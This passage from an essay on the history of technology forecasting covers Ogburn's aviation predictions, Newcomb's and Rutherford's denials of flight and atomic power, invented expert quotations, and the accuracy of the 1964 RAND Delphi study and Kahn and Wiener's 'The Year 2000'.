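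In 1878 William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, said that Americans needed the telephone more than the British did, because Britain had a "superabundance of messengers, errand boys and things of that kind". The remark often appears in collections of famous mistakes, but his comparison of the two markets held for several decades. Britain adopted the telephone much more slowly than the United States, partly because of the Post Office's own policies. Preece was wrong to assume that errand boys' wages would stay low.

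Pool's explanation would also help account for Wise's result, since Wise asked only about technical expertise. Book and Frontani cite a later study in which high-school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to foresee whether a technology would succeed.

There are two reasons for caution, however. Book and Frontani say that Pool himself had some difficulty identifying what set the better forecasters apart. Also, some of his best examples were people who could make their own predictions come true. Bell described a network in a letter to investors, who then paid for one. A journalist who wrote the same letter would have deserved more credit as a forecaster but been less likely to turn out right.

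### Ogburn and the family aircraft

William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, tried to predict the effects of inventions systematically. He was known for the idea of "cultural lag", that laws and habits take years to adjust to a new machine. If so, a government that knew which machines were coming could start adjusting early.

In 1937 Ogburn directed a report for the US government, *Technological Trends and National Policy*. According to Time's *Whither Technology?*, it ran to 450,000 words, and President Roosevelt took it with him on a weekend cruise. It named 13 inventions whose effects the government should study. Of these, television, plastics, air conditioning, synthetic rubber and the mechanical cotton picker all became important within about twenty years. Growing crops in trays of water and making petrol from coal did not, at least in the United States. The report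 correctly predicted that the cotton picker would displace farm workers across the South, which happened after the Second World War. But the 13 did not include antibiotics, radar, jet engines or nuclear power, which all had major effects around the world within about a decade.

Ogburn then applied the same approach to a single invention in *The Social Effects of Aviation* (1946), which he wrote with Gilfillan, who had predicted the home theatre, and another colleague. They looked for effects in 21 areas of life, including religion, crime and farming. One of their first predictions astonished the sociologist Daniel Bell, whom Caslon Analytics quotes: "Aviation will probably have the effect of reducing the number of births slightly."

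Ogburn reasoned by analogy with the car. He believed some couples had put off having a child because they were saving for a car. An aircraft would be another large expense, so if families bought aircraft as they had bought cars, some would have fewer children.

Many people compared aircraft with cars. A post-war newsletter from the Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade group, argued that flying was where motoring had been 25 years earlier. It said that cars had been a luxury until the country spent $25 billion on roads, and that aircraft now needed airports in the same way. The newsletter estimated that six million Americans had some training or special interest in flying. The manufacturers had a reason to like the comparison with cars, because they wanted to sell aircraft and have somebody else pay for the airports.

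The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Social and Cultural History of Aviation and Spaceflight* praises Ogburn for his restraint in a period of "intense and misguided optimism", because he paid attention to what ordinary people thought about flying instead of what promoters said.

The analogy still failed, mainly because few families bought aircraft. American manufacturers sold about 35,000 civil aircraft in 1946 and only about 3,500 in 1949. More airports could solve only one of the problems private pilots faced. A driver can learn in a few weeks and leave from home in most weather, whereas a private pilot needs a licence, an airfield, clear weather and another vehicle at the destination.

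The claim about cars was doubtful too. Between 1945 and 1955, the number of cars in the United States doubled, and annual births rose from 2.9 million to about 4 million. These increases don't quite refute Ogburn, because he was comparing births with what they would have been otherwise, and rising incomes let many couples afford both a car and a child. But they suggest that the price of a car had only a minor influence on family size.

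Even if Ogburn was right about the families who did buy aircraft, the effect was tiny. The United States has never had many more than 220,000 private aircraft, and businesses own a good share of them. Suppose that each one had cost its owners one child. Over 25 years with about four million births a year, the loss would have been

$$\frac{220{,}000}{25 \times 4{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.2\%.$$

That is far too small to detect among everything else that changed the birth rate, so the word "slightly" makes the prediction almost impossible to disprove.

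## Experts who called flight and atomic energy impossible

In the early 1900s, many well-informed Americans doubted that anyone could build an aircraft. Some gave detailed reasons shortly before the Wright brothers flew in December 1903. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power in 1933, nine years before the first nuclear reactor ran. These experts were not all wrong for the same reason, although people often cite them to argue that an expert's claim that something is impossible means little.

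### Newcomb on weight and wings

In September 1901, *McClure's Magazine* printed *Is the Airship Coming?* by the astronomer Simon Newcomb, then one of the most famous American scientists. Newcomb argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold ($2^3$) but its wing area only fourfold ($2^2$), so each square foot of wing has to support twice the weight. He saw the same limit in animals. Insects fly easily, but the condor, which weighs much less than a man, reportedly struggles to fly after a heavy meal. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

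Newcomb went further in an essay of October 1903, after a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River. He now thought he had shown, as completely as anyone can show a physical fact, that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces would carry people long distances through the air. He reprinted the essay in 1906 in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. The Wright brothers had been flying for more than two years by then, but few people had seen them.

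The scaling law is correct, but it doesn't rule out flight, because a larger machine can fly faster. A wing's lift is proportional to its area times the square of its speed $v$. If a machine is $n$ times as large in every dimension, its lift has to rise by $n^3$ to match its weight, while its wing area rises by only $n^2$. This gives

$$n^2 v^2 \propto n^3, \quad \text{so} \quad v \propto \sqrt{n}.$$

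Doubling the machine's size therefore requires 41% more speed, and a machine a hundred times as large has to fly ten times as fast, which is possible with a powerful enough engine.

Newcomb knew that speed produces lift. He wrote that a wing ten feet square could carry a man at no more than "a few hundred feet a second", but asked "How is he ever going to stop?", since the machine would fall as soon as it slowed down. He was picturing too small a wing. The Wrights' aircraft had about 510 square feet, five times as much. *The Early History of the Airplane* reports that its longest flight that December covered 852 feet in 59 seconds against a 20 mph wind, so it was moving through the air at about 30 mph, or 44 feet per second. An aircraft can also touch the ground while still moving and slow down afterwards.

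Newcomb could have learned in 1901 from Otto Lilienthal's glides that a large wing could carry a man and usually bring him down safely without an engine. Lilienthal, a German engineer, had made some 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896.

Newcomb also accepted Alexander Graham Bell's objection that the law applies only to enlarged copies of the same design. The Wrights had seen the law's effect as boys, when each larger copy of a toy helicopter flew worse than the last. Their aircraft had two thin wings braced with struts and wire, which gave a large area for little weight. They didn't need the "new metal" or "new force" that Newcomb had called for. Their engine was more powerful than they had planned, so they could add 150 pounds to a 600-pound design, partly to strengthen the wings.

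### The New York Times on ten million years

The New York Times published an editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, two days after Langley's machine fell into the river and 69 days before the Wright brothers' first powered flight. The editorial supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. It concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine "in from one million to ten million years".

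The writer had multiplied the figures for birds by a thousand, mainly because a bird tries to fly and a machine does not. That premise was faulty because the inventor does the trying. An inventor can also change a wing in an afternoon and keep whatever works, while evolution needs many generations to do the same.

But the editorial was partly a joke. The writer made fun of the pilot's cork jacket and probably didn't intend ten million years as a serious estimate. *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, by the aircraft builders' association EAA, continues the joke with a title that subtracts 69 days from a million years. The editorial's serious claim, that inventors could spend their effort "more profitably" on something else, was also wrong.

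Other newspapers gave no reasons for dismissing flight. The Washington Post declared in 1897, "It is a fact that man can't fly," according to the FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness*. About three years later, a Post writer forecast scheduled passenger flights between cities.

### Wilbur Wright's doubt in 1901

The Wrights also had doubts. In the summer of 1901, when Wilbur was 34, their new glider produced much less lift than they had calculated. According to *Not within a Thousand Years*, Wilbur later wrote that he had then predicted "that men would sometime fly, but that it would not be within our lifetime". Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)* gives another version, without a source, in which he told Orville that man would not fly for fifty years. Orville remembered it as a thousand years, and Time repeats that figure as Wilbur's prediction. All three versions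 date from after the brothers had succeeded, when a gloomier prediction made their story more dramatic.

Wilbur's faulty premise was a single number. Engineers calculated lift as

$$L = k \, S \, V^2 \, C_L,$$

where $S$ is the wing area, $V$ the speed, $C_L$ a figure for the wing's shape and angle, and $k$ a constant for the pressure of moving air. The accepted value of $k$ was 0.005, from an eighteenth-century study of windmills. The true value is about 0.0033, so the formula promised about 50% more lift than the glider could produce.

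The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* describes how the brothers found the error by testing. They mounted a model wing and a flat plate on a free-turning wheel, fixed the wheel to a bicycle and rode it through Dayton as fast as they could. The wheel turned, but the two forces would have balanced if Lilienthal's published tables and the constant had both been right. The brothers then built a wind tunnel and measured 38 model wings at many angles. By mid-December they knew that the constant was wrong and that Lilienthal's tables, which they had doubted, were largely correct. They had also misapplied the tables to wings of different proportions.

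Wilbur's gloom had lifted before then. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a speech he gave to engineers in Chicago on 18 September 1901, the month of Newcomb's first article, he said that the main problem left was balance and steering. O'Malley's *It was encouraging to learn that the work of predecessors could not* reproduces a passage by the brothers' biographer Fred Kelly on Orville's later account. Orville said it had been encouraging to find the old data unreliable, because it meant that people needed more knowledge, not that they could never fly. Wilbur had at first drawn the opposite conclusion from the same disappointing glider.

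In the "fifty years" version, Wilbur adds that he has avoided all predictions ever since, but in January 1908 he told his friend Octave Chanute that he still expected an independent solution to take rivals at least five years (Wright, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). French pilots were flying well by 1909, though by then they had watched Wilbur's demonstrations. The brothers also underestimated the effects of their invention. *Another Hope Fading*, a newspaper article, quotes them as expecting aircraft to be useful mainly for war and for reaching inaccessible places, and not to revolutionise transport.

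### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split atoms by firing protons at them in the Cambridge laboratory of Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus. A popular newspaper announced "limitless energy" and said the world's electrical power might multiply 160 times, according to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*.

At a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". He allowed that a single reaction could release far more energy than the proton had brought in, but said experimenters could not expect to gain any on average. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, quotes the London Times report of his remarks.

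His reasoning is easy to follow with numbers. A proton that splits a lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electronvolts (MeV), and the experimenter might have spent only 0.5 MeV on accelerating it. But nearly all the protons miss. If one in 100 million succeeds, a plausible round figure for such a beam, the energy returned for each unit spent is

$$\frac{17}{10^8 \times 0.5} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-7},$$

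or about a third of a millionth. The newspaper's factor of 160 probably came from comparing one successful reaction with one proton and ignoring the misses.

Rutherford was right about proton beams, and the blog post defends him on those grounds. But he wrongly assumed that experimenters would always have to supply the particle that starts each reaction. The shorter version of his remark in Today in Science History doesn't mention protons, so it reads as a denial of atomic power by any method.

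Historians also disagree about whether Rutherford believed it. John Jenkin, quoted in the same post, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and adopted "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared the energy would be released before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. A reader of the blog post objected that scientists are too ambitious to suppress a great discovery for such reasons.

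Rutherford's public statements don't show whether he saw the danger, because he would have made the same denial either way. His argument about protons was sound, so he had no need to lie. But if Jenkin is right that Rutherford was hiding the danger, we can't use the remark to judge his skill as a forecaster.

### From neutrons to a reactor

The missing idea came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany and was living in London. Rutherford's remark annoyed him. While waiting for a traffic light in Southampton Row that autumn, Szilard thought about neutrons, which one of Rutherford's colleagues had discovered the year before. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it as it repels a proton. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, an experimenter would have to supply only the first neutron. The two it released could cause two more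 reactions, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings there would be more than $10^{24}$ reactions, enough to use up much of a kilogram of material.

*Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the official report of the Leicester meeting in the journal *Nature*, called hopes of atomic power "the merest moonshine" but also said that the neutron would certainly be a very powerful research tool.

Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, but he didn't know which element would work and wrongly suspected beryllium. In Rome, Enrico Fermi was already bombarding uranium with neutrons, and his team must have split some of it without realising. Fermi thought he had made new elements heavier than uranium, according to a Royal Society memoir reproduced by New Energy Times. By December 1938 Szilard had become so discouraged that he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent in secret,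 to say it was no longer needed.

That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element a little over half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split in two, which Frisch called fission. Within about three months, groups in Paris and New York had shown that each fission releases extra neutrons.

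Szilard later recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what he meant, said about 10%. Fermi went on to build a reactor from uranium and graphite under the stands of a sports ground in Chicago. It sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942 and produced about half a watt.

### Clarke's two failures

Arthur C. Clarke, the English science-fiction writer, divided such mistakes into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a *failure of nerve*, forecasters have all the relevant facts but can't accept the conclusion they support. In a *failure of imagination*, they reason correctly from the facts they have but don't allow for an important fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke gave Newcomb as an example of the first and Rutherford as an example of the second.

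The labels "failure of nerve" and "failure of imagination" both fit fairly well, since Lilienthal's glides were public knowledge in 1901, whereas nobody knew about fission in 1933. But neither label fits Wilbur Wright. He reasoned sensibly from a standard table that was wrong, so he needed better measurements more than nerve or imagination.

The labels are also much easier to apply afterwards. Someone who rejects a sound invention and someone who rejects a perpetual-motion machine may both feel that the facts support them. Clarke nevertheless proposed a general rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. Newcomb, who was 66 in 1901, and Rutherford, who was 62 in 1933, fit the rule, but Clarke had picked them because they were wrong.

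### How often denials are right

Famous errors are a strongly biased sample of past predictions. In 1911, when an aviator flew from St Louis to New York, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* already quoted Newcomb's "demonstration" as a mistake. Nobody had a reason to quote the ideas he correctly rejected. The table lists six of his denials, all from the two articles on flying.

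| What Newcomb rejected | Result |
|---|---|
| A machine of known materials that could carry a man | Wrong by December 1903 |
| A flying machine that could carry more than its owner | Wrong by 1908 |
| Flying from Boston to New York faster than the train | Wrong |
| Airships as ordinary carriers of passengers and freight | Right, apart from a few services before 1937 |
| Making rain by exploding dynamite in the sky | Right |
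| A balloon held up by a thin shell with no air inside | Right so far |

He was right about three of the six, and all three errors follow from his mistake about wings. His advice on airships was also good. He recommended one at least 800 feet long and thought it might travel much faster than an ocean liner. In 1936, the German airship *Hindenburg*, 804 feet long, traveled much faster than ocean liners.

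Some denials also came with a condition that turned out to matter. In 1869, Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* considered a machine driven by human muscles and concluded that man would not fly until somebody found a stronger and lighter material. The first human-powered flight over a mile-long course came in 1977, in an aircraft made largely of thin aluminium tubes and plastic film.

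An invented example shows how a collection of experts' errors can mislead. Suppose inventors propose 100 machines, of which ten will work within twenty years. Experts reject 80 of the 90 that won't work and three of the ten that will. They are right in 80 of 83 rejections, or 96%, and a machine they reject has a less than 4% chance of working, compared with 10% for all the machines proposed. A book of famous mistakes would include only the three wrong rejections.

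Published claims that a technology was impossible were probably too unreliable to treat as final. In Wise's sample of American predictions, forecasts of no change were about as accurate as forecasts of change, and fewer than half of all the forecasts came true. But these results don't support Clarke's rule that claims of impossibility are very probably wrong.

Perpetual motion is a useful test of the popular lesson that experts can be wrong about what is impossible. In 1848 Scientific American called flying machines and perpetual motion "very old and unfortunate acquaintances", in a passage that the bookseller Ptak reproduces. The Wrights recalled that people still classed the two together around 1900. Flight proved possible, but perpetual motion still contradicts the conservation of energy. Yet *Historical Perspective*, on a website named after an eighteenth-century inventor's supposed perpetual-motion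 wheel, retells Newcomb's mistake. That story can encourage belief in any impossible machine, because it isn't about the machine itself.

### Invented quotations

Some of the best-known denials never happened. In the most popular one, Charles Duell, the head of the US Patent Office, announces in 1899 that "everything that can be invented has been invented". No one has found a record of Duell saying this, and the line appeared as a joke in the British humour magazine *Punch* that same year. In 1902 Duell said nearly the opposite, that the inventions of the new century would make all earlier ones look insignificant.

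Henry Ellsworth, an earlier head of the US Patent Office, was marvelling at how fast inventions were arriving when he wrote in 1843 that their progress seemed to "presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". He wrote this in a report that included plans for more of them.

Nobody has found a source from the time for another popular story, that Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. IBM has suggested that the story began in 1953, when Watson's son told shareholders about a sales trip for one new model. The company had expected orders for five machines and came back with 18. If so, the forecast covered only one expensive product on one trip, and it was too low by a factor of less than four.

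Invented or exaggerated quotations, such as the "thousand years" attributed to Wilbur Wright, make experts look worse than they were. They also leave out the reasoning, the only part a later forecaster could learn from. Readers can find Newcomb's mistakes in his articles, but the sentence falsely attributed to Duell contains no argument to check.

### Cheap fusion and nuclear vacuum cleaners

Experts and salesmen also expected too much of atomic energy. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, expected people's children to have electricity "too cheap to meter". In 1955 Alex Lewyt, who ran a vacuum cleaner company, said nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners would probably exist within ten years. In 1958 Ford showed a model of a car with a small reactor in the back. The US government spent about a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered bomber before giving up in 1961.

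These ideas ran into a problem of scale, as Newcomb thought aircraft would. A reactor needs heavy shielding however little power it produces, so shielding makes up most of a small reactor's weight. A generator that runs on the heat of decaying plutonium needs less shielding but produces little power. The one on NASA's *Curiosity* rover contains 4.8 kg of plutonium dioxide and produced about 110 watts when new. A 500-watt vacuum cleaner would need about four and a half times that power.

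Fusion, which joins light nuclei together instead of splitting heavy ones, is harder to judge. Homi Bhabha, who led India's nuclear programme, predicted in 1955 that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In January 1958 Cockcroft, whose proton beam had prompted Rutherford's remark, said he was 90% certain that a British machine called ZETA had achieved fusion through heat. His colleagues withdrew the claim within months, although Clarke's rule implies that Cockcroft, a distinguished scientist of 60, was almost certainly right.

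In December 2022 an American laboratory fired lasers at a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the electricity supply, and no fusion plant yet sells power. Rutherford's objection still applies to the simplest method, firing a beam of particles at a cold target, because most of the particles lose their energy without causing a reaction.

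Some experts made more careful forecasts. In December 1945, four months after Hiroshima, Sir John Anderson, who chaired Britain's atomic energy committee, said nuclear power would take many years to compete with other energy sources, except for limited and specialised purposes. The newspaper report *Atomic Energy* adds that he saw no reason to expect industry to use atomic explosions directly as a source of power. He was right on both points. Britain opened its first full-size nuclear power station in 1956, and American attempts to use nuclear explosions commercially never succeeded.

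By a lenient standard, the prediction of nuclear devices in the home could count as partly correct. Millions of households own a smoke detector that contains a tiny amount of radioactive americium, though it runs on an ordinary battery.

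## The RAND Delphi study and The Year 2000

Forecasting became a profession in the United States in the 1960s, when research institutes began to employ people full time to study the future. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, left to co-found the Hudson Institute in 1961, and it soon had at least 80 staff. In 1965 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up a thirty-member Commission on the Year 2000. *Our Future History*, published by the Institute for the Future, recounts that Olaf Helmer, who had worked on forecasting methods at RAND, co-founded the institute in 1968.

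Time's *The Futurists* called extrapolation the basic tool of forecasting, but the new professionals also had their own methods. Kahn wrote "scenarios", which describe several alternative futures in some detail. Helmer and his colleagues developed the *Delphi method*, a survey in which anonymous experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds.

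### Four rounds of questionnaires

The RAND researchers believed that experts were more likely than other people to be right about their own field, particularly when the experts agreed, but distrusted committees. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, recalls their worry that the loudest person would prevail over the one with the soundest argument, and that people would not abandon an opinion in front of their peers. RAND had also tried combining the tips of horse-racing experts, because it could check those forecasts within a day. The Delphi method pools opinions similarly, but without a meeting.

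Theodore Gordon, then a consultant to RAND, ran the 1964 study with Helmer. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The others included Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Ithiel de Sola Pool, who later collected predictions about the telephone. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14.5 people replied. For the science panel, the rounds went as follows:

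1. The experts listed inventions that they thought the world urgently needed and could have within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer reduced their answers to 49 items.
2. For each item, the experts divided their probability among periods running from 1965 to after 2013, or "never". Gordon and Helmer converted the answers into 50% dates, as they did for weather forecasts, and found the median and the range of the middle half.
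3. Gordon and Helmer announced the ten items on which the panel roughly agreed and invited objections. They also sent back 17 of the other 39, some of them reworded, and asked anyone whose date fell outside a stated range to explain why.
4. The experts saw the majority's view of the items still in dispute, along with the minority's reasons, and gave new dates.

The table shows how two of the science panel's forecasts changed. The years in brackets are the range of the middle half of the panel's answers.

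| Forecast | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some control over hereditary defects through changes to genes | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide use of drugs to change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

Across all the questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated, the range typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. It is hard to tell how much of this came from better reasoning. The median for personality drugs moved from 2000 to 1983 in the last round, even though the panel had just read the minority's reasons for a later date. Gordon and Helmer also changed the wording between rounds, and the panels' membership changed too. Between 36% and 53% of each panel's members answered only one questionnaire, so some of the new dates came from new people.

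The experts disagreed more about distant events. For an event with a median date $x$ years away, the middle half of the answers ran, on average, from about

$$\tfrac{2}{3}x \ \text{ to } \ \tfrac{5}{3}x$$

years away. A median of 2000 therefore went with a range from about 1988 to 2024. Because the range measures only disagreement, a panel whose members all made the same mistake would have a very narrow one.

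### A dozen forecasts and what happened

The table compares twelve of the forecasts with the outcomes. It counts a forecast as right if the event happened by the end of the panel's range.

| Forecast | Median (range) | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite communication system | 1968 (1967–1970) | Intelsat reached worldwide coverage in 1969 | Right |
| Simple, cheap birth control | 1970 (1970–1983) | The pill had been on sale since 1960 | Right |
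| New synthetic materials for ultra-light construction | 1971 (1970–1978) | Carbon-fibre plastics in use by the early 1970s | Right |
| Air traffic control tracks all aircraft | 1974 (1970–1977) | Many small aircraft flew untracked | Wrong |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 (1972–1988) | Depends on what "reliable" means | Unclear |
| Wide use of drugs to change personality | 1983 (1980–2000) | Antidepressants common by 2000, but as medical treatment | Unclear |
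| Controlled fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No fusion plant sells power | Wrong |
| Machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | No such machine by 2000 | Wrong |
| Control of regional weather at acceptable cost | 1990 (1987–2000) | Cloud seeding has only small effects | Wrong |
| Rocket propellant made on the Moon | 1990 (1980–2020) | Nobody has made any there | Wrong |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 (1983–2000) | Vaccines still target particular diseases | Wrong |
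| Some control over hereditary defects through changes to genes | 2000 (1990–2010) | Doctors in Paris reported success in 2000 | Right |

Leaving out the two unclear forecasts, four of ten were correct, a hit rate of 40%. Three of the four successes were due within seven years, and the pill was already on sale. The forecast about genes is much more impressive. In April 2000 the Paris doctors reported that they had treated infants with an inherited immune deficiency by adding a working gene to cells from the infants' bone marrow. The minority on the science panel had argued that such a treatment would take longer or never come, because doctors would have to intervene in the embryo.

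A 40% hit rate is not bad in itself, because the panels gave each event only a 50% chance of happening by its median date. But Gordon and Helmer also asked some of the panels when they would be 90% confident. That date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. The median for fusion power was 22 years after the study, so the experts would have been about 90% confident of having it by

$$1964 + 1.8 \times 22 \approx 2004.$$

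The same calculation for the other five failures gives dates from 1982 to 2018, and none of those events had happened by its date either. If the experts had been well calibrated, about one of the ten forecasts would have missed its 90% date, but six did. A different dozen would give a different count, and 1.8 is only a typical ratio, but the gap is large enough to suggest serious overconfidence.

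**Machine intelligence.** Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel when computers would become "the most significant intelligence on earth". Opinions varied widely, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They replaced this with a question about when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. In the last round they defined understanding as the ability to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The range narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000, and the median moved from 1995 to 1990.

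The new wording made the forecast much easier to score, but it replaced a question about the most powerful intelligence on Earth with one about passing a test. AI models that can read the questions on such a test and answer them as well as very able people arrived in the 2020s, more than thirty years after the median date.

**Jobs.** The same panel expected automation to displace a quarter of the workforce in offices and services, with a median date between 1974 and 1979. Nearly all its members expected automation to cause very serious unemployment, and a third expected social upheaval. Gordon and Helmer warned that paid work might become "a privilege", though one participant objected that there was "no relation between level of technology and level of employment". The number of Americans in work rose from about 69 million in 1964 to 99 million in 1979, and unemployment was lower in 2000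 than in 1964. Computers took over many office tasks, so the panel was partly right about feasibility but wrong about the effect on employment.

**Population.** The population panel predicted 5.1 billion people in 2000, about 17% fewer than the actual 6.1 billion. Its members expected birth rates to fall sooner than they did. The world had about 3.1 billion people when they answered and was growing by roughly 2% a year. Simple extrapolation would have given

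$$3.1 \text{ billion} \times 1.02^{37} \approx 6.5 \text{ billion},$$

which is only about 6% too high. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short article for RAND, points out that the panel expected 8 billion people by 2100, but the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020. It passed 8 billion two years later.

**Space.** The panels' combined forecasts included a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and a crewed landing on Mars by 2000. The panels implicitly assumed that the United States would keep spending on space as it had during the race to the Moon, but NASA's share of federal spending fell from a peak of over 4% in 1966 to about 1% by 1975. The weapons panel partly avoided this problem by giving separate dates for normal development and for a crash programme. It expected a crash programme to at least halve the waiting time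 for more than half of the weapons.

### How the forecasters judged their own work

No one seems to have scored all six panels in full. Gordon mentions a review from 1970, but most of the forecasts had not come due by then. In his own quick look back, he lists 13 forecasts that were "on target" and five big misses, which would be a hit rate of 72%. This is too generous, because he ignores the dates and counts "more reliable weather forecasts" as a success, although the panel had predicted "reliable" ones. He also leaves out some clear failures, such as the prediction of a new physical theory that would clear up the confusion between quantum mechanics and relativity.

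*Prospects of Technological Progress* (Helmer, 1967), a paper for a conference in Tokyo, provides a better test of confidence. In it, Helmer sorted developments expected by 2000 into groups by how likely he thought they were. His "virtually certain" group had mixed results. As he expected, the population passed 5 billion, its growth slowed, and the world economy roughly tripled. But he also expected cash to nearly disappear and people to settle on the Moon, and neither had happened by 2000.

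Helmer called six more developments "still very probable":

- fusion power at a competitive price
- control of regional weather
- large-scale mining of the oceans
- artificial life in a test tube
- immunisation against all bacterial and viral diseases
- highly intelligent machines that work with scientists and engineers

None of the six had clearly happened by 2000, though AI models now do the last. His least likely group included control over hereditary defects, which doctors had just begun to achieve in 2000.

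RAND also published a severe attack on the Delphi method, *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974). Sackman examined about 150 studies and related works and concluded that the method was unreliable and that nobody had validated it. He argued that its agreement was often "manipulated group suggestion", because participants learn what the majority thinks and feel pressure to join it. In many cases, experts and lay people gave indistinguishable answers. He recommended that governments and companies stop using the method until experiments supported it, but acknowledged that he had not read all the applications and had not proved that most results were wrong.

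In experiments RAND ran in 1968, groups of students estimated almanac facts, and face-to-face discussion made their estimates less accurate more often than not. This supports keeping panelists anonymous, but the students' questions had answers that somebody already knew. A panel forecasting whether there will be fusion power in 1986 may have no relevant knowledge to pool. Gordon himself concluded that Delphi is "no more accurate, probably, than any expert, single or composite". He valued it mainly for collecting ideas and the reasons behind disagreements.

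By 1977 some of the early enthusiasm had faded. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from an international research institute in Austria, noted "a slight disenchantment" with the field. It argued that people should judge a forecast by whether it helps them separate uncertainty they can reduce from uncertainty they can't.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The Commission on the Year 2000 asked Kahn, one of its members, to prepare a list of likely developments as a starting point for its discussions. He and Anthony Wiener, a colleague at the Hudson Institute, turned the institute's work into *The Year 2000* (1967), which became one of the best-known books in professional forecasting.

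Most of *The Year 2000* consists of scenarios that Kahn and Wiener did not present as predictions. Their "surprise-free" projection continued the trends of the time without major shocks. They thought it might be the most probable of a thousand possible futures and still have less than one chance in a hundred of occurring. They pointed out that thirty years without any surprises would be very surprising. It would therefore be unfair to score this projection as a forecast.

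But *The Year 2000* also includes a table of 100 technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". These are predictions by any ordinary standard, and they all had the same deadline, the end of the century.

### Albright's eight judges

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked how many of the 100 innovations had arrived on time. Muehlhauser describes the procedure and thought it reasonable enough that he did not repeat the scoring. Eight judges with experience in various scientific fields, in industry and universities, independently rated every forecast on a five-point scale:

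1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that had come true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that had come true.
3. "Not Yet": something that might still happen.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts passed. These were the four best and the four worst:

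| Best-rated forecasts | Worst-rated forecasts |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, both local and worldwide | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive use of computers in business | Nuclear explosives for digging, mining and generating power |
| Satellite broadcasts direct to homes | Cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
| Many uses for lasers and masers (similar devices that use microwaves) | Human hibernation for hours or days |

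The judges differed greatly in how many of the innovations they thought had happened. They agreed most about clearly worded forecasts, such as the one about satellite broadcasts, and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". One judge could think that every gym used such techniques, while another could think that none of them were real innovations.

The averaging rule also produces some odd results. If seven judges chose "Okay" and one chose "Not Yet", the average would be

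$$\frac{7 \times 2 + 3}{8} = 2.125,$$

and the forecast would fail although seven of the eight judges thought it had come true. If four chose "Bingo" and four chose "Not Yet", the average would be exactly 2, and the forecast would pass although half of the judges thought it had not happened. The scale combines two questions, whether the innovation arrived and how impressive the prediction was. A simple majority vote on the first question might have given a noticeably different figure from 45%.

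### Why computing forecasts did better

Albright also sorted the forecasts into the nine fields listed in his Bell Labs abstract, also titled *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002): infrastructure and transport, health, materials, defence, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. The judges rated about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication as correct, but no more than about half in any other field. If computers and communication contained 20 of the 100 forecasts, for example, it would account for 16 of the 45 successes, and only 36% of the remaining forecasts would have been rated correct.

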